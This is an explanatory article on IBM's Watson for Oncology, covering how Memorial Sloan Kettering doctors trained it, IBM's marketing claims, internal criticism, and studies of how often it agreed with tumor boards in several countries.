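# IBM Watson for Oncology and its training at Memorial Sloan Kettering

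## What Watson for Oncology was and how it produced a recommendation

Watson for Oncology was a clinical decision-support system, software that suggested treatments for individual cancer patients and left the decision to their clinicians. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK) in New York trained it. IBM began selling it to hospitals around 2014 and had shelved it by July 2021. It sold better in Asia than in the United States.

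In many hospitals, a tumor board, also called a multidisciplinary team, decides how to treat a cancer patient. Specialists in surgery, radiation and drug treatment review the patient's history, scans and pathology together and agree on a plan. Lin, Pokorny and colleagues pointed out in *Computational prediction of multidisciplinary team decision-making for adjuvant breast cancer drug therapies* (2016) that hospitals had no digital way to pass this expertise from one center to another. Tumor boards are also slow. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by Ross and Swetlitz for the health news outlet STAT, described a board of 20 doctors at Manipal Hospitals in India who typically studied their cases for a week and then spent an hour discussing them. One of the hospital's doctors said the board had to leave out five cases for every one it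 took up.

### From a quiz show to cancer

IBM built Watson to play the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and in 2011 it beat the champion Ken Jennings. Customers then wanted a Watson of their own, but IBM had little to sell them, according to *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former IBM managers and scientists. Executives chose to focus on health care, the largest industry in the United States and rich in data, and they started with cancer.

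Some people at IBM had doubts. David Ferrucci, the scientist behind Watson, warned colleagues that it identified word patterns and predicted answers for one game, and that it might fail a second-grade reading test. Years later, Martin Kohn, who had been chief medical scientist at IBM Research, recalled proposing something narrower than cancer treatment, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a specific drug. "I was told I didn't understand," Kohn told Lohr. At the time, however, Kohn promoted the cancer project in public and, in Memorial Sloan Kettering's joint announcement with IBM, called cancer care exactly the type of grand challenge that Watson could help address.

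IBM and MSK announced their agreement on March 22, 2012. They planned to begin with lung, breast and prostate cancer, to pilot the tool with a few oncologists late that year, and to distribute it more widely in late 2013. Mark Kris, the MSK lung cancer specialist who helped lead the work, explained the project by saying that 85% of cancer patients are treated outside specialized centers and that new developments can take years to reach their doctors. Fitzgerald (2012), in *IBM, NYC hospital training Watson supercomputer in cancer*, reported for the Associated Press that both sides had invested in the project and that IBM had not yet decided how to market it.

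A first commercial version, called Interactive Care Insights for Oncology, followed in February 2013. IBM and MSK launched it with the health insurer WellPoint, starting with lung cancer. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, two American medical groups, the Maine Center for Cancer Medicine and WESTMED, agreed to test it and report on its usability.

### Customers, coverage and price

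The first notable hospital customer was Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, which IBM (2014) named in October 2014 among the organizations bringing Watson to market. Accounts differ on whether it was the first hospital to adopt the system. *Bumrungrad aims to grow more than 10%*, in The Nation, described it as one of four hospitals worldwide, and the first outside North America, to implement the system. Kim (2018), a manager at the hospital, called it the first in the world in *AI and Healthcare* and dated the launch to about two years earlier.

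Manipal was the first hospital in India to adopt the system. In China IBM sold it through a local partner, Hangzhou CognitiveCare, and Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Watson Health to be used in 21 hospitals in China* (2016) reported that 21 hospitals planned to adopt it in the first round. DOTmed later listed new users in Australia, Mexico, Brazil, Taiwan, Slovakia and Poland, and three more in South Korea. In September 2017 Ross and Swetlitz counted only two US hospitals that had adopted it, one of them Jupiter Medical Center in Florida.

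After nearly six years of work, the system covered seven types of cancer. IBM executives told Ross and Swetlitz that it would cover 12 by the end of 2017, enough to account for 80% of the world's cancer cases. IBM later said it covered 13, in a statement that Best Practice AI's *IBM Health's Watson for Oncology is criticised* quotes from the news site Gizmodo.

Hospitals paid a fee for each patient. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's Watson Health division, said it ranged from $200 to $1,000, depending on how many Watson products the hospital bought. Hospitals could also pay extra for consulting and for linking the system to their electronic records. Without that link, staff had to type in each patient's details.

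It is unclear how many hospitals used Watson for Oncology. In September 2017 IBM claimed that more than 50 hospitals on five continents used it and that it had helped 14,000 people, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM publishes ‘Get the Facts’ webpage after STAT investigation*. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, a 2018 Dutch study, cited IBM's website for a figure of more than 150 hospitals in 11 countries. In August 2018 John Kelly, an IBM senior vice president, gave the most often repeated figures, 230 hospitals and 84,000 patients. In his text as published in Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* (2018), Kelly was counting hospitals and health organizations that used any of three IBM cancer tools. The statement Gizmodo quoted gave the same two numbers for Watson for Oncology alone. Kelly's version is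 more specific, so 230 is best read as an upper limit for Watson for Oncology. All of these counts come from IBM, and none measures how often doctors at a given hospital consulted the system.

### From patient record to colored list

In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) ran 88 breast cancer cases from a New Jersey hospital through Watson for Oncology. One patient was a 66-year-old woman with a small, early-stage tumor that had not reached the lymph nodes. The tumor was high-grade, meaning its cells looked aggressive under the microscope. It had estrogen and progesterone receptors but lacked the growth-promoting protein HER2, and a gene test indicated a high risk of recurrence.

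The system took in each of those facts as an attribute. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) reports that the breast cancer module had 270 attributes, including family history, other illnesses, organ function and earlier treatment. The system used only those relevant to the patient. At Bumrungrad, one of two trained nurses typed in the data and an oncologist checked the entries. At Jupiter, a single nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering data and then clicked a button labeled "Ask Watson". IBM said the system could also extract a good deal of text from patient records automatically, though a clinician had to verify it.

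The manual listed types of cases that the system did not support, and for these it returned no recommendation. The 2018 study *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* gives two examples from lung cancer: patients with isolated metastatic tumors, and patients whose tumors carried a driver mutation (a genetic change that fuels the cancer's growth) and had progressed during treatment for metastatic disease. Hospitals could therefore compare their doctors with the system only on cases it accepted, which matters when interpreting later results.

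For a supported case, a model compared the patient's attributes with what it had learned from training cases, each of which paired a patient description with the treatment that MSK doctors judged correct. Suwanvecho and colleagues call these cases the system's "source of ground truth", meaning the standard for a correct answer. For breast cancer, the developers worked through more than 550 cases in rounds. MSK experts scored the system's options, and the developers fed the scores back into the system. The literature describes the learning method only in general terms. A 2026 systematic review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, classes the product as a knowledge-based system with limited machine learning, meaning that it relies on knowledge selected and organized by experts.

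Within a minute, the system returned a list of treatments in three classes. "Recommended" treatments appeared in green, "for consideration" in a color that different users describe as orange, amber or yellow, and "not recommended" in red. For the 66-year-old woman, the system proposed CMF, a combination of three chemotherapy drugs. All three breast cancer specialists who reviewed the case chose a different chemotherapy. For drugs, the list also gave doses, side effects and ways to manage them, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, a 2021 Chinese study.

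Published accounts differ on what green meant. McNamara and colleagues, several of whom worked for IBM, define a green, or recommended, treatment as the approach that MSK preferred. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, a 2020 study from a Beijing hospital, defines it as a treatment with strong evidence behind it. Where good trials have settled a matter, the two definitions will usually lead to the same drug. Where trials are few, the definitions differ, and the MSK one is more accurate, because Ross and Swetlitz found that MSK doctors could enter their own recommendations even when the evidence was thin. The system also treated options in the middle class, "for consideration", as acceptable, so a doctor who chose one was not counted as going against it.

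### The articles beside the recommendation

Each treatment had links to published studies beside it, and the doctor could click on a treatment to see the research supporting it. These links came from a separate search. Suwanvecho and colleagues describe a large collection of oncology journals, other peer-reviewed publications and treatment guidelines, including those of the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), which doctors widely use as a standard. Language-processing software searched this collection for articles that matched the patient's characteristics and the listed treatments. MSK had selected some of the literature.

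Watson showed articles alongside its recommendation but did not use them to generate it. Ross and Swetlitz reported that the recommendation came from the training by MSK doctors, regardless of which articles the search found. IBM disputed the tone of their journalistic investigation, but the paper by Suwanvecho and colleagues, some of them IBM employees, is consistent with their account. In that paper, the training cases supply the ground truth, and text processing is used to find matching articles.

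The evidence Watson displayed could fail to match the patient it was advising on. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon at Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea, sometimes asked about patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. The system would recommend a taxane, a kind of chemotherapy that Kang normally used only after such spread, and support it with a study of patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. The study showed that taxanes worked in those patients. Kang could not find out why the taxane was on the list, because the system showed supporting evidence for a treatment but did not explain how it had chosen it.

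### IBM's claims about the system

IBM had described a more ambitious system. In 2012 Kohn and a colleague from MSK presented a Watson that would analyze millions of pages of patient records and medical literature, form a long list of hypotheses, and assign each a confidence level. InformationWeek's *IBM Watson Finally Graduates Medical School* reported the plan, which also drew on an MSK database covering 1.2 million patients over more than 20 years. The partners' announcement that year promised a system based on outcomes as well as evidence. According to the joint release from IBM, WellPoint and Memorial Sloan Kettering, by the 2013 launch Watson had taken in more than 600,000 pieces of medical evidence and two million pages of text, and could sift through 1.5 million patient records.

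An IBM sales representative said that the product could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. When Ross and Swetlitz asked whether relying on one hospital had biased the system, DiSanzo answered, "The bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have." IBM later explained that DiSanzo had meant Watson in general. For Watson for Oncology the answer was wrong, because the volume of text in the store did not affect which treatment turned green. Patient outcomes did not affect it either, because the training taught the system which treatments MSK doctors preferred, rather than which treatments patients had lived longer after receiving.

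Some customers believed that the system drew on treatment experience from around the world. At Jupiter, a thoracic specialist told patients that it amounted to "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group, thought that its database held the results of colon cancer treatment by clinicians worldwide. IBM's executives sometimes made more cautious claims than those in its advertising. They acknowledged to Ross and Swetlitz that the system needed more data on real patients before it could find patterns and suggest cutting-edge treatments. Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at IBM, described recommendations based on trial results and patient data as a future goal.

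Watson for Oncology was separate from the Oncology Expert Advisor, a Watson project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, though people often confuse the two. MD Anderson abandoned its project after spending $62 million on it, and that failure is not evidence about the product that MSK trained.

### The end of the product

Song (2019) wrote in *Konyang University Hospital adds Watson for genomic data analysis* that by June 2019 Watson for Oncology was "quickly losing popularity" in South Korean hospitals. Two years later Lohr reported that IBM had discontinued Watson for Genomics, a sister product for interpreting genetic tests, at the end of 2020, and had "also shelved" Watson for Oncology. Lohr did not make clear whether both ended at the same time. Advisory Board's *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?* (2021) uses the firmer word "discontinued",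 but it summarizes Lohr's article and adds no independent evidence. No known IBM notice gives a date for the end of sales or support. The available evidence shows only that IBM had given up the product by mid-July 2021.

On January 21, 2022, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion (Ridley, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). IBM kept the core Watson technology. Francisco Partners (2022) named the main products in the deal, including the MarketScan research databases, the Micromedex drug reference and a line of medical imaging software, but did not name Watson for Oncology. The sale closed on June 30, 2022, and the business was renamed Merative. Nothing in the announced terms suggests that Merative took over Watson for Oncology, which IBM had shelved at least six months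 before signing the deal.

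## How Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors trained the system, and whose judgment it learned

Watson could search the medical literature, but it could not reliably work out from an article how to treat a patient. In an IEEE Spectrum interview quoted by Dark Daily, Mark Kris, who led the training at MSK, said that Watson worked from statistics and that the information doctors use to change their care "may not be the major point of the study".

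Andrew Seidman, a breast cancer specialist and another of MSK's lead trainers, called treatment guidelines "vague" at a conference in March 2016, according to CancerNetwork's *IBM Watson Collaboration Aims to Improve Oncology Decision Support Tools*. For metastatic breast cancer, the guidelines leave many options open, and the choice depends on the patient's earlier treatment, symptoms, other illnesses and wishes. Young oncologists learn to make such choices by seeing patients, typically 200 to 400 new ones during their specialty training. Seidman said MSK also used cases to train the computer, as if it were an apprentice.

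### The training steps

Doctors and IBM engineers first had to decide which attributes the system needed. In early 2013 MSK was using its own patients' records, with names removed, to teach Watson which facts mattered, such as blood results, tumor size, mutations and spread to other organs. The ASCO Post's *IBM's Watson Goes Through Basic Training in Oncology* described this work and noted that the system would at first advise only on drugs. MSK added advice on surgery and radiation after early users said that drug advice alone was not enough.

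Zauderer, Gucalp and Epstein reported in 2014 on a pilot in which six oncologists from MSK's regional clinics, none of them involved in developing the system, entered their own cases. The doctors found some of the first set of about 20 attributes on the form irrelevant and said that entering a case took too long. They also wanted to know how the system scored and ranked treatments.

The team then prepared training cases, taking some from patient records and making up others. In *Beyond Jeopardy!* (2013), a conference abstract on the lung cancer prototype, MSK, IBM and WellPoint reported training the first models on 525 anonymized patient cases and 420 "manufactured" ones.

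For each case, the MSK doctors and the system each sorted the possible treatments into green, yellow and red, and the team compared the results. Seidman described this step in a 2017 talk, which Chief Healthcare Executive's *Watson for Oncology is Learning Daily, but Still Lacking Validation* covered. Most disagreements were between yellow and green. The team dreaded those between red and green, where the doctors recommended a treatment that the system ruled out, or the reverse. The MSK doctors decided who was right. They usually decided their own choice was better, though Seidman said they sometimes concluded that "Watson got that one right and we got it wrong".

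When Watson gave a bad answer, the doctors and engineers looked for the cause, changed the system, and then ran more cases. "When it misfires, we look under the hood," Seidman said in the same talk, as quoted in The ASCO Post's *Computer-Based Support May Allow Physicians to Spend More Time on Human Aspects*.

### The bladder cancer session

In 2017 Ross and Swetlitz sat in on a training session in Manhattan for their STAT investigation. (The reprint in Scientific American dates the original September 5, 2016, a year too early. Gorski's blog post of September 11, 2017, *IBM's Watson versus cancer*, refers to the investigation as published the week before.) Five IBM engineers sat across a table from three MSK oncologists: a surgeon, a radiation specialist and a specialist in drug treatment.

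Within minutes they were stuck on what the system should recommend for patients whose bladder cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One option was to remove the bladder. Tim Donahue, the surgeon, said that the operation seldom cures such patients and that, in his experience, it does not help them live longer. The other option was more chemotherapy, combined with radiation. No strong evidence favored either. "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," said Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation specialist, who pointed out that not every decision had a randomized trial behind it.

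The doctors assigned colors anyway and moved on to other scenarios. They had a large body of research to go by for some scenarios, but not for many others. A treatment that three people had agreed on in a meeting could appear on a customer's screen in the same green as one supported by large trials. A careful reader might have noticed the difference from the linked articles.

The session was one of many over several months. The team planned to give the system real MSK cases at later sessions, so that repetition would reinforce what the doctors had taught it. According to The ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care*, John Kelly of IBM said in 2017 that Watson needed about 30 days to learn a cancer, down from six to nine months. The bladder cancer work took longer than 30 days.

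Training also had to continue after a module went on sale. Kris told Ross and Swetlitz that updating had "been a struggle". A presentation at one cancer conference had changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week, but the team could not update the system that quickly because it had to add both new literature and new cases. The Chinese study *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, which used versions from 2017, reports that the MSK team updated the database every one to two months.

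### Early tests at MSK

The first published tests measured how well the system reproduced MSK's decisions. The 2013 lung cancer abstract reported that accuracy was improving and that every treatment plan followed guidelines. Some patients needed more than the guidelines offered. In 11% of cases, doctors had to deal with a dangerous metastasis before starting the guideline treatment, and the developers wanted the system to learn how MSK handled such situations.

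*Assessing the performance of Watson for oncology, a decision support system* (Kris, Gucalp and colleagues, 2015) used 20 cases from the practices of two MSK lung cancer specialists, all patients who had come in 2014 to discuss their first drug treatment. According to a later summary in The ASCO Post, the system matched the MSK doctors' recommendation 50% of the time for lung cancer, and in 16 advanced cases, 88% of the treatments patients had received fell into its top two classes, green and orange. If both figures refer to the same 16 patients, about eight had received a green treatment and six an orange one. A separate MSK study of early breast cancer found more than 90% agreement.

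A score of 50% on lung cancer, the first disease the team had worked on, was modest after three years, and the sample was tiny. Because the system was scored against what MSK doctors had done, even a perfect score would have shown only that it had learned to copy them.

### From patient records to invented patients

By 2018 MSK was describing the training cases differently. It told STAT that the team had started with historical patient cases in 2014, while the product was still in development. IBM then decided that synthetic cases, which describe invented patients, would work better. MSK said the doctors designed these cases to represent groups of its actual patients.

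MSK said it made the change partly because cancer treatment moves quickly. A record from several years ago may show a drug that no specialist would now choose, and a system that learned from such records would recommend outdated care. MSK also said that synthetic cases let the doctors include a wider range of treatments than the hospital's patients had received.

The first reason is valid if the treatment in the record counts as the right answer, because the system then learns old treatments from old records. But the doctors could have kept the real patient's description and paired it with the treatment they would choose today. That would have solved the problem of outdated care without inventing patients, although it would not have supplied examples of situations missing from the records.

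The change was also less clear-cut than MSK's account suggests. Invented patients already made up 44% of the cases in the 2013 prototype. In the autumn of 2017, Seidman said that some training cases were real and others were composite or made up. The bladder cancer team was also planning to use real cases that year. Yet an internal IBM presentation from July 2017 describes the training cases as synthetic. No published account explains the discrepancy, but the presentation may have referred only to the core training cases, and the team may have used real ones for practice and testing.

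In its marketing, IBM gave customers a simpler account of the training. Product information dated February 2017 referred to "thousands of historical cases", and in 2018 Kelly said at an IBM event that Watson had taken in all of MSK's data on past patients and their results.

### Norden's slides

Much of what outsiders know about the training cases comes from inside IBM. In June and July 2017, Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, gave two presentations on the product's problems, which IBM shared widely among the division's managers. STAT published the presentations' main contents in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018).

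The July slides blamed the "inadequacy of the training cases". One or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer. Across eight cancers, the number of training cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. IBM had set these numbers "without statistical input".

By Seidman's comparison, 106 cases is at most about half of what an oncologist sees in specialty training, and the trainee starts with a medical degree. Even twenty yes-or-no attributes of a patient can combine in more than a million ways (2^20). The system did not need a case for each combination, because most are rare or make no medical difference, and it also drew on knowledge that experts had organized for it. But somebody had to check whether a few hundred cases covered the combinations that matter, and a statistician could have helped IBM estimate that.

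The most alarming example in the slides involved a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. The system recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab (Avastin). In the United States, the drug carried the strongest type of safety warning, which stated that it can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients who are bleeding seriously. MSK said it believed the recommendation came from IBM's testing of the system and that no real patient had received it. The documents do not mention harm to any patient.

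This error more likely came from a gap in the training than from a preference of MSK's doctors, because the warning left little room for opinion. If no training case had paired this kind of lung cancer with severe bleeding, the system may have given its usual answer. However, STAT did not report the cause.

Other faults Norden listed concern judgment. Some of MSK's recommendations departed from the NCCN guidelines, and some rested on what the slides called an "unconventional interpretation of evidence". The system was also slow to take in new research. Norden reported that company specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", though the published passages do not give a rate.

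Customers had complained to IBM in private. A doctor at Jupiter, the Florida hospital, told IBM executives that the system was "a piece of s—" and that the hospital had bought it partly for marketing. "We can't use it for most cases," the doctor said. IBM employees, including developers and oncologists, had confided to Norden that the product was "very limited". In the same month as the first presentation, Deborah DiSanzo of IBM told STAT that doctors had said they would revolt if IBM took the system away.

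The slides suggested that data from Cota, which collects cancer patients' records, could improve the system, and Norden left IBM for a job at Cota in August 2017. His interest in that remedy is a reason for some caution about the tone of the slides, but it casts less doubt on the case counts, which IBM could easily have corrected. In the replies that STAT printed, neither IBM nor MSK disputed the counts or the number of doctors. MSK's spokeswoman, Caitlin Hool, said that the criticism reflected "the robust nature of the process" of building the product, and that the tool provided safe options but was not equivalent to care at MSK.

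### Did the system learn preference in place of evidence?

Critics conflated three complaints: that too few doctors trained the system, that the patients used in training were invented, and that the training ignored what happened to patients after treatment.

The complaint about the number of doctors is well supported. Ross and Swetlitz put the total at a couple of dozen, or about three for each of the seven cancers the system then covered. Norden's figure was lower. The three doctors at the bladder cancer session each came from a different specialty, so even there a question about surgery went to only one surgeon. Nigam Shah, a data scientist at Stanford, told STAT that customers believed they were getting the consensus of MSK's "entire brain trust" when they were getting that of a small part of it.

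A larger group of MSK doctors would still have represented one hospital. Martijn van Oijen, a Dutch epidemiologist, said that MSK had top specialists but no monopoly on expertise. Doctors in several countries found that the advice did not suit their patients. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, warned that the system would learn biases of race, gender and class from the hospital's generally affluent patients. MSK answered that the literature it supplied included European journals such as *The Lancet* and the *BMJ*. That answer did not address much of the criticism, because the articles did not determine the recommendations. IBM said that hospitals could adapt the system to local practice and that it had convened international advisers.

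The use of invented patients matters less than the headlines suggested, because the doctors would also have taught Watson their preferences by choosing treatments for real patients. STAT had reasoned that those preferences drove the recommendations because the cases were synthetic. Training on past treatment decisions would have been better because it would have included the habits of more doctors, but they would all still have been MSK doctors. The main danger of inventing patients is that doctors write the cases they expect and leave out unusual ones, such as a man with lung cancer who is bleeding. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford specialist in medical data, therefore wanted proof that the synthetic cases resembled real patients.

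Seidman, who trained the system at MSK, agreed with critics that it was not yet learning from patients' outcomes. In 2016 he had spoken of linking doctors' choices to patients' results so that the system could learn from them. In the autumn of 2017 this was still on the development team's to-do list, according to Targeted Oncology's *IBM's Watson a Potentially Valuable Partner for Oncologists*. Doing it well would have been very difficult. Lynda Chin, who had led the separate Watson project at MD Anderson, said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were not very many for finding patterns of response. Hospital records can also mislead, because doctors tend to give the harshest treatments to patients strong enough to bear them, and those patients may live longer anyway. Relying on experts was therefore reasonable, but IBM should have told customers plainly that it was doing so.

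Seidman defended that choice openly. The trainers used large randomized trials where they could and smaller trials otherwise. But some patients are too ill or unusual to enter any trial, and for them MSK had "a very unapologetic bias" toward its own knowledge and experience. Seidman told Ross and Swetlitz that such experience was "the next best thing" to randomized trials, and that doctors who rarely see a given cancer should have access to it.

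This is a good argument for a doctor with no specialist nearby, because an experienced opinion about a rare case is worth having. But if one or two doctors wrote the cases for a cancer, MSK's thousands of patients influenced the system only through what those doctors remembered and had concluded. The argument also covers only the cases that trials leave open. It does not explain why the system sometimes departed from national guidelines, unless the guidelines were vague on those points or did not cover them, and the published parts of the slides do not give enough examples to tell. The charge that MSK taught preference in place of evidence is too broad, because its doctors taught their preference only where they had no evidence and otherwise taught their reading of the evidence. The system used the same three colors for both kinds of recommendation.

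Norden proposed two ways to fix the training. IBM could add cases until they reflected MSK's practice, with statisticians setting the minimum number. Or it could base the recommendations on standard guidelines, adapt them to each country, and label MSK's own approaches. With the second method, a doctor in Bangkok or Seoul could have told which advice came from the guidelines and which was MSK's opinion.

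IBM did move toward guidelines. It told STAT in July 2018 that it had released 11 updates in the past year, including national guidelines for cancers from colon to liver. Guidelines were already among the system's inputs in December 2016, when The Hospitalist listed them alongside more than 1,000 training cases and MSK's internal guidelines. The updates may have changed how much weight guidelines carried, but IBM did not explain this, and STAT could not establish whether the company had adopted either of Norden's proposals. Hospitals that tested Watson for Oncology in different years were therefore testing somewhat different systems.

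## How often the system agreed with doctors in India, South Korea, China and elsewhere

Hospitals that tested Watson for Oncology mostly measured concordance, the share of cases in which the doctors' treatment matched the system's advice. Researchers took patients whose treatment doctors had decided, entered each case into the system, and looked for the doctors' choice in the colored list. If G is the number of cases in which that choice was green, O the number in which it was orange, and N the number of cases compared, then

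concordance = (G + O) / N

A stricter version counts only green treatments as agreement. In both versions, a treatment that is red or missing from the list counts as disagreement.

The agreement rate also depends on which patients are counted. For *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients*, doctors in Changsha started with 182 lung cancer patients. They excluded 33 whose cases the system did not support and found agreement in 98 of the other 149, or 66%. Counting all 182 patients would have lowered the rate to 54%.

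### The Manipal study

The best-known result comes from Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues compared the system's advice with the tumor board's decisions on 638 breast cancers from 2014 to 2016 (*Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, 2018). They ran all the cases through the system in 2016. Drugs and guidelines had changed in the meantime, so the board then did a blinded review of the cases where it had disagreed with the system.

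The paper's abstract gives only the final figure, 93%. In *Journal Review*, a blog post on the study's methods, Enrico Coiera (2018) pointed out two lower figures in the body of the paper. The case numbers below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| What counts as agreement | Share | Cases out of 638 |
|---|---|---|
| Green only, board's original decision | 46% | 293 |
| Green or orange, board's original decision | 73% | 466 |
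| Green or orange, after the board reconsidered disagreements | 93% | 593 |

The board reconsidered about 172 cases and then agreed with the system in about 127 of them. It did not reconsider the 466 cases in which it had already agreed. Some of those decisions might also have changed by 2016, but the study could not detect this. As Coiera argued, the second review could therefore only raise agreement or leave it unchanged. If the board had replaced one in ten of the 466 treatments with something the system rejected or did not list, final agreement would have been about 86%.

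Coiera concluded that only the 73% figure was usable. That is a little harsh, because comparing a 2014 decision with 2016 software is unfair to the doctors. Agreement in 2016 cannot have been higher than 93%. It would have been lower than 73% only if the board had changed its mind about more than 127 of the treatments on which it had agreed with the system. That seems unlikely, since the 2016 software still listed those treatments as acceptable.

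It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from medical progress. A board that sees the same difficult case twice may choose differently the second time for no particular reason, and rechecking only the disagreements turns some of that variation into agreement. IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, a blog post about the 2016 conference version of the study, gave the final figure as 90% and described the rise as a sign that Watson had "stayed up-to-speed with the science". The study did not test whether the rise came from medical progress or from variation in the board's choices. In Changsha, where the patients had all started treatment within a few months, the doctors also reconsidered their disagreements with Watson, and the result did not change.

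Coiera also objected that the study left out four rarer types of breast cancer because nobody had trained the system to treat them, so the result does not apply to all breast cancers. Two senior oncology trainees read the records and entered the data by hand, and the study did not check whether they would have entered the same case in the same way. They may have done much of the difficult work before the software began. The paper also did not report how many treatments the orange class usually contained, which matters because a list of ten is more likely to include the doctors' choice than a list of two.

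Three of the authors worked for IBM's Watson Health division, including Andrew Norden, who had presented the critical internal slides in 2017. A fourth had retired from IBM Research.

### Results from other hospitals

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* lists 26 studies of the system, in which it agreed with doctors between 23% and 96% of the time. The lowest figure comes from a small group of 95 South Korean breast cancer patients, and the highest from an even smaller group of 24 Chinese women with ovarian cancer.

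Two studies from Gil Medical Center in Incheon, the first South Korean hospital to adopt the system, found much higher agreement when orange options counted as well as green ones. Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019) reported in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* that Watson rated the tumor board's choice green for 32 of 69 patients (46%) and green or orange for 60 (87%). Their conclusion gives the second figure as 88.4%, apparently by mistake.

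*Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) covered 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer at the same hospital. Agreement was 42% counting only green options and 88% counting orange ones too. The paper is unclear about whether the board decided independently. According to one passage, the board had made its recommendations earlier, but according to another, it made the final decision with reference to the system's choice. If the board saw the advice first, that probably raised agreement. A larger South Korean study of 656 colon cancers (Lee and colleagues, 2018) found agreement of 49% and 66% on the same two measures.

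*Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement for 250 colorectal cancer patients at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, the highest of the larger Chinese results. The tumor board did not see the system's advice. But the doctors excluded cases the system did not support and patients who refused guideline treatment, and they sent suggestions for improving the system while the study was running. The developers acted on six of the eight suggestions, for example by adding a test for a genetic feature of the tumor, so the 91% is partly a result for software that had been adjusted in response to the hospital's criticism.

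Agreement was lower at other Chinese hospitals. In Qingdao, *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported 54% agreement for 235 stomach cancer patients, after leaving out 63 whom the system did not cover. In Nanjing, *Concordance assessment of Watson for Oncology in breast cancer chemotherapy* reported 69% agreement between the system and the treating oncologists of 1,301 patients, but only 25% when counting just the treatments the system marked green, meaning "recommended". In Beijing, *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* reported 73% agreement for 165 cases of advanced lung cancer.

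In Copenhagen, doctors agreed with the system in about a third of 31 test cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 50%, even if the cases were typical of the hospital's patients. It is unclear whether the doctors counted orange treatments as agreement.

| Place | Cancer | Patients | Compared with | Green only | Green or orange | IBM involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
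| Bengaluru, India | Breast | 638 | Board | 46% | 73%; 93% after second look | Three IBM authors, one retired from IBM |
| South Korea (Lee, 2018) | Colon | 656 | Board | 49% | 66% | Not recorded |
| Incheon, South Korea | Colorectal | 69 | Board | 46% | 87% | No IBM authors |
| Incheon, South Korea | Stomach | 65 | Board | 42% | 88% | No IBM authors |
| Shanghai, China | Colorectal | 250 | Board | 81% | 91% | No IBM authors; software updated on the hospital's feedback |
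| Changsha, China | Lung | 149 | Board | 42% | 66% | No IBM authors |
| Qingdao, China | Stomach | 235 | Board | 43% | 54% | No IBM authors |
| Nanjing, China | Breast | 1,301 | Treating oncologists | 25% | 69% | Authors declared no conflicts of interest |
| China | Cervical | 246 | Usual care | 42% | 73% | Not recorded |
| Copenhagen, Denmark | Not recorded | 31 test cases | Hospital's doctors | About one third; definition unclear | | Not recorded |

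In seven of these studies, doctors' choices matched a green option in 41% to 49% of cases, across five kinds of cancer and three countries. When orange options also count as agreement, and Manipal's original decisions are used, the range for the same seven studies is 54% to 88%. Much of the variation in the headline results therefore depends on how often doctors chose an orange option.

### Pooled results

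Zhou, Zeng and Li combined nine studies with 2,463 patients in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (2021). Watson rated the tumor boards' choice green in 1,299 cases, or 52.7%. The abstract leads with 81.5%, the share rated green or orange. That share covers only eight studies and 1,807 patients, because Zhou and colleagues had no separate count of orange treatments for Lee's 656 patients. It also conflicts with their table of results by cancer stage, which adds up to 84.2%.

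The pooled figure also includes Manipal's second comparison. The three breast cancer studies produced 792 agreements, and the two smaller ones had only 252 patients between them, so Manipal must have contributed at least 540 agreements. Its first comparison produced only about 466. Using that first comparison instead and adding Lee's patients, with the 66% agreement that the 2026 review reports for them, lowers the pooled result to between 72% and 74%.

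In *A systematic review of concordance studies using Watson for Oncology* (2020), Draulis, Rhee and colleagues at IBM reviewed nine breast cancer studies with 4,427 patients from India, China and Thailand. The system agreed more often with tumor boards (90.7%) than with individual clinicians (59.9%). The team suggested that boards follow evidence and guidelines more closely than doctors working alone.

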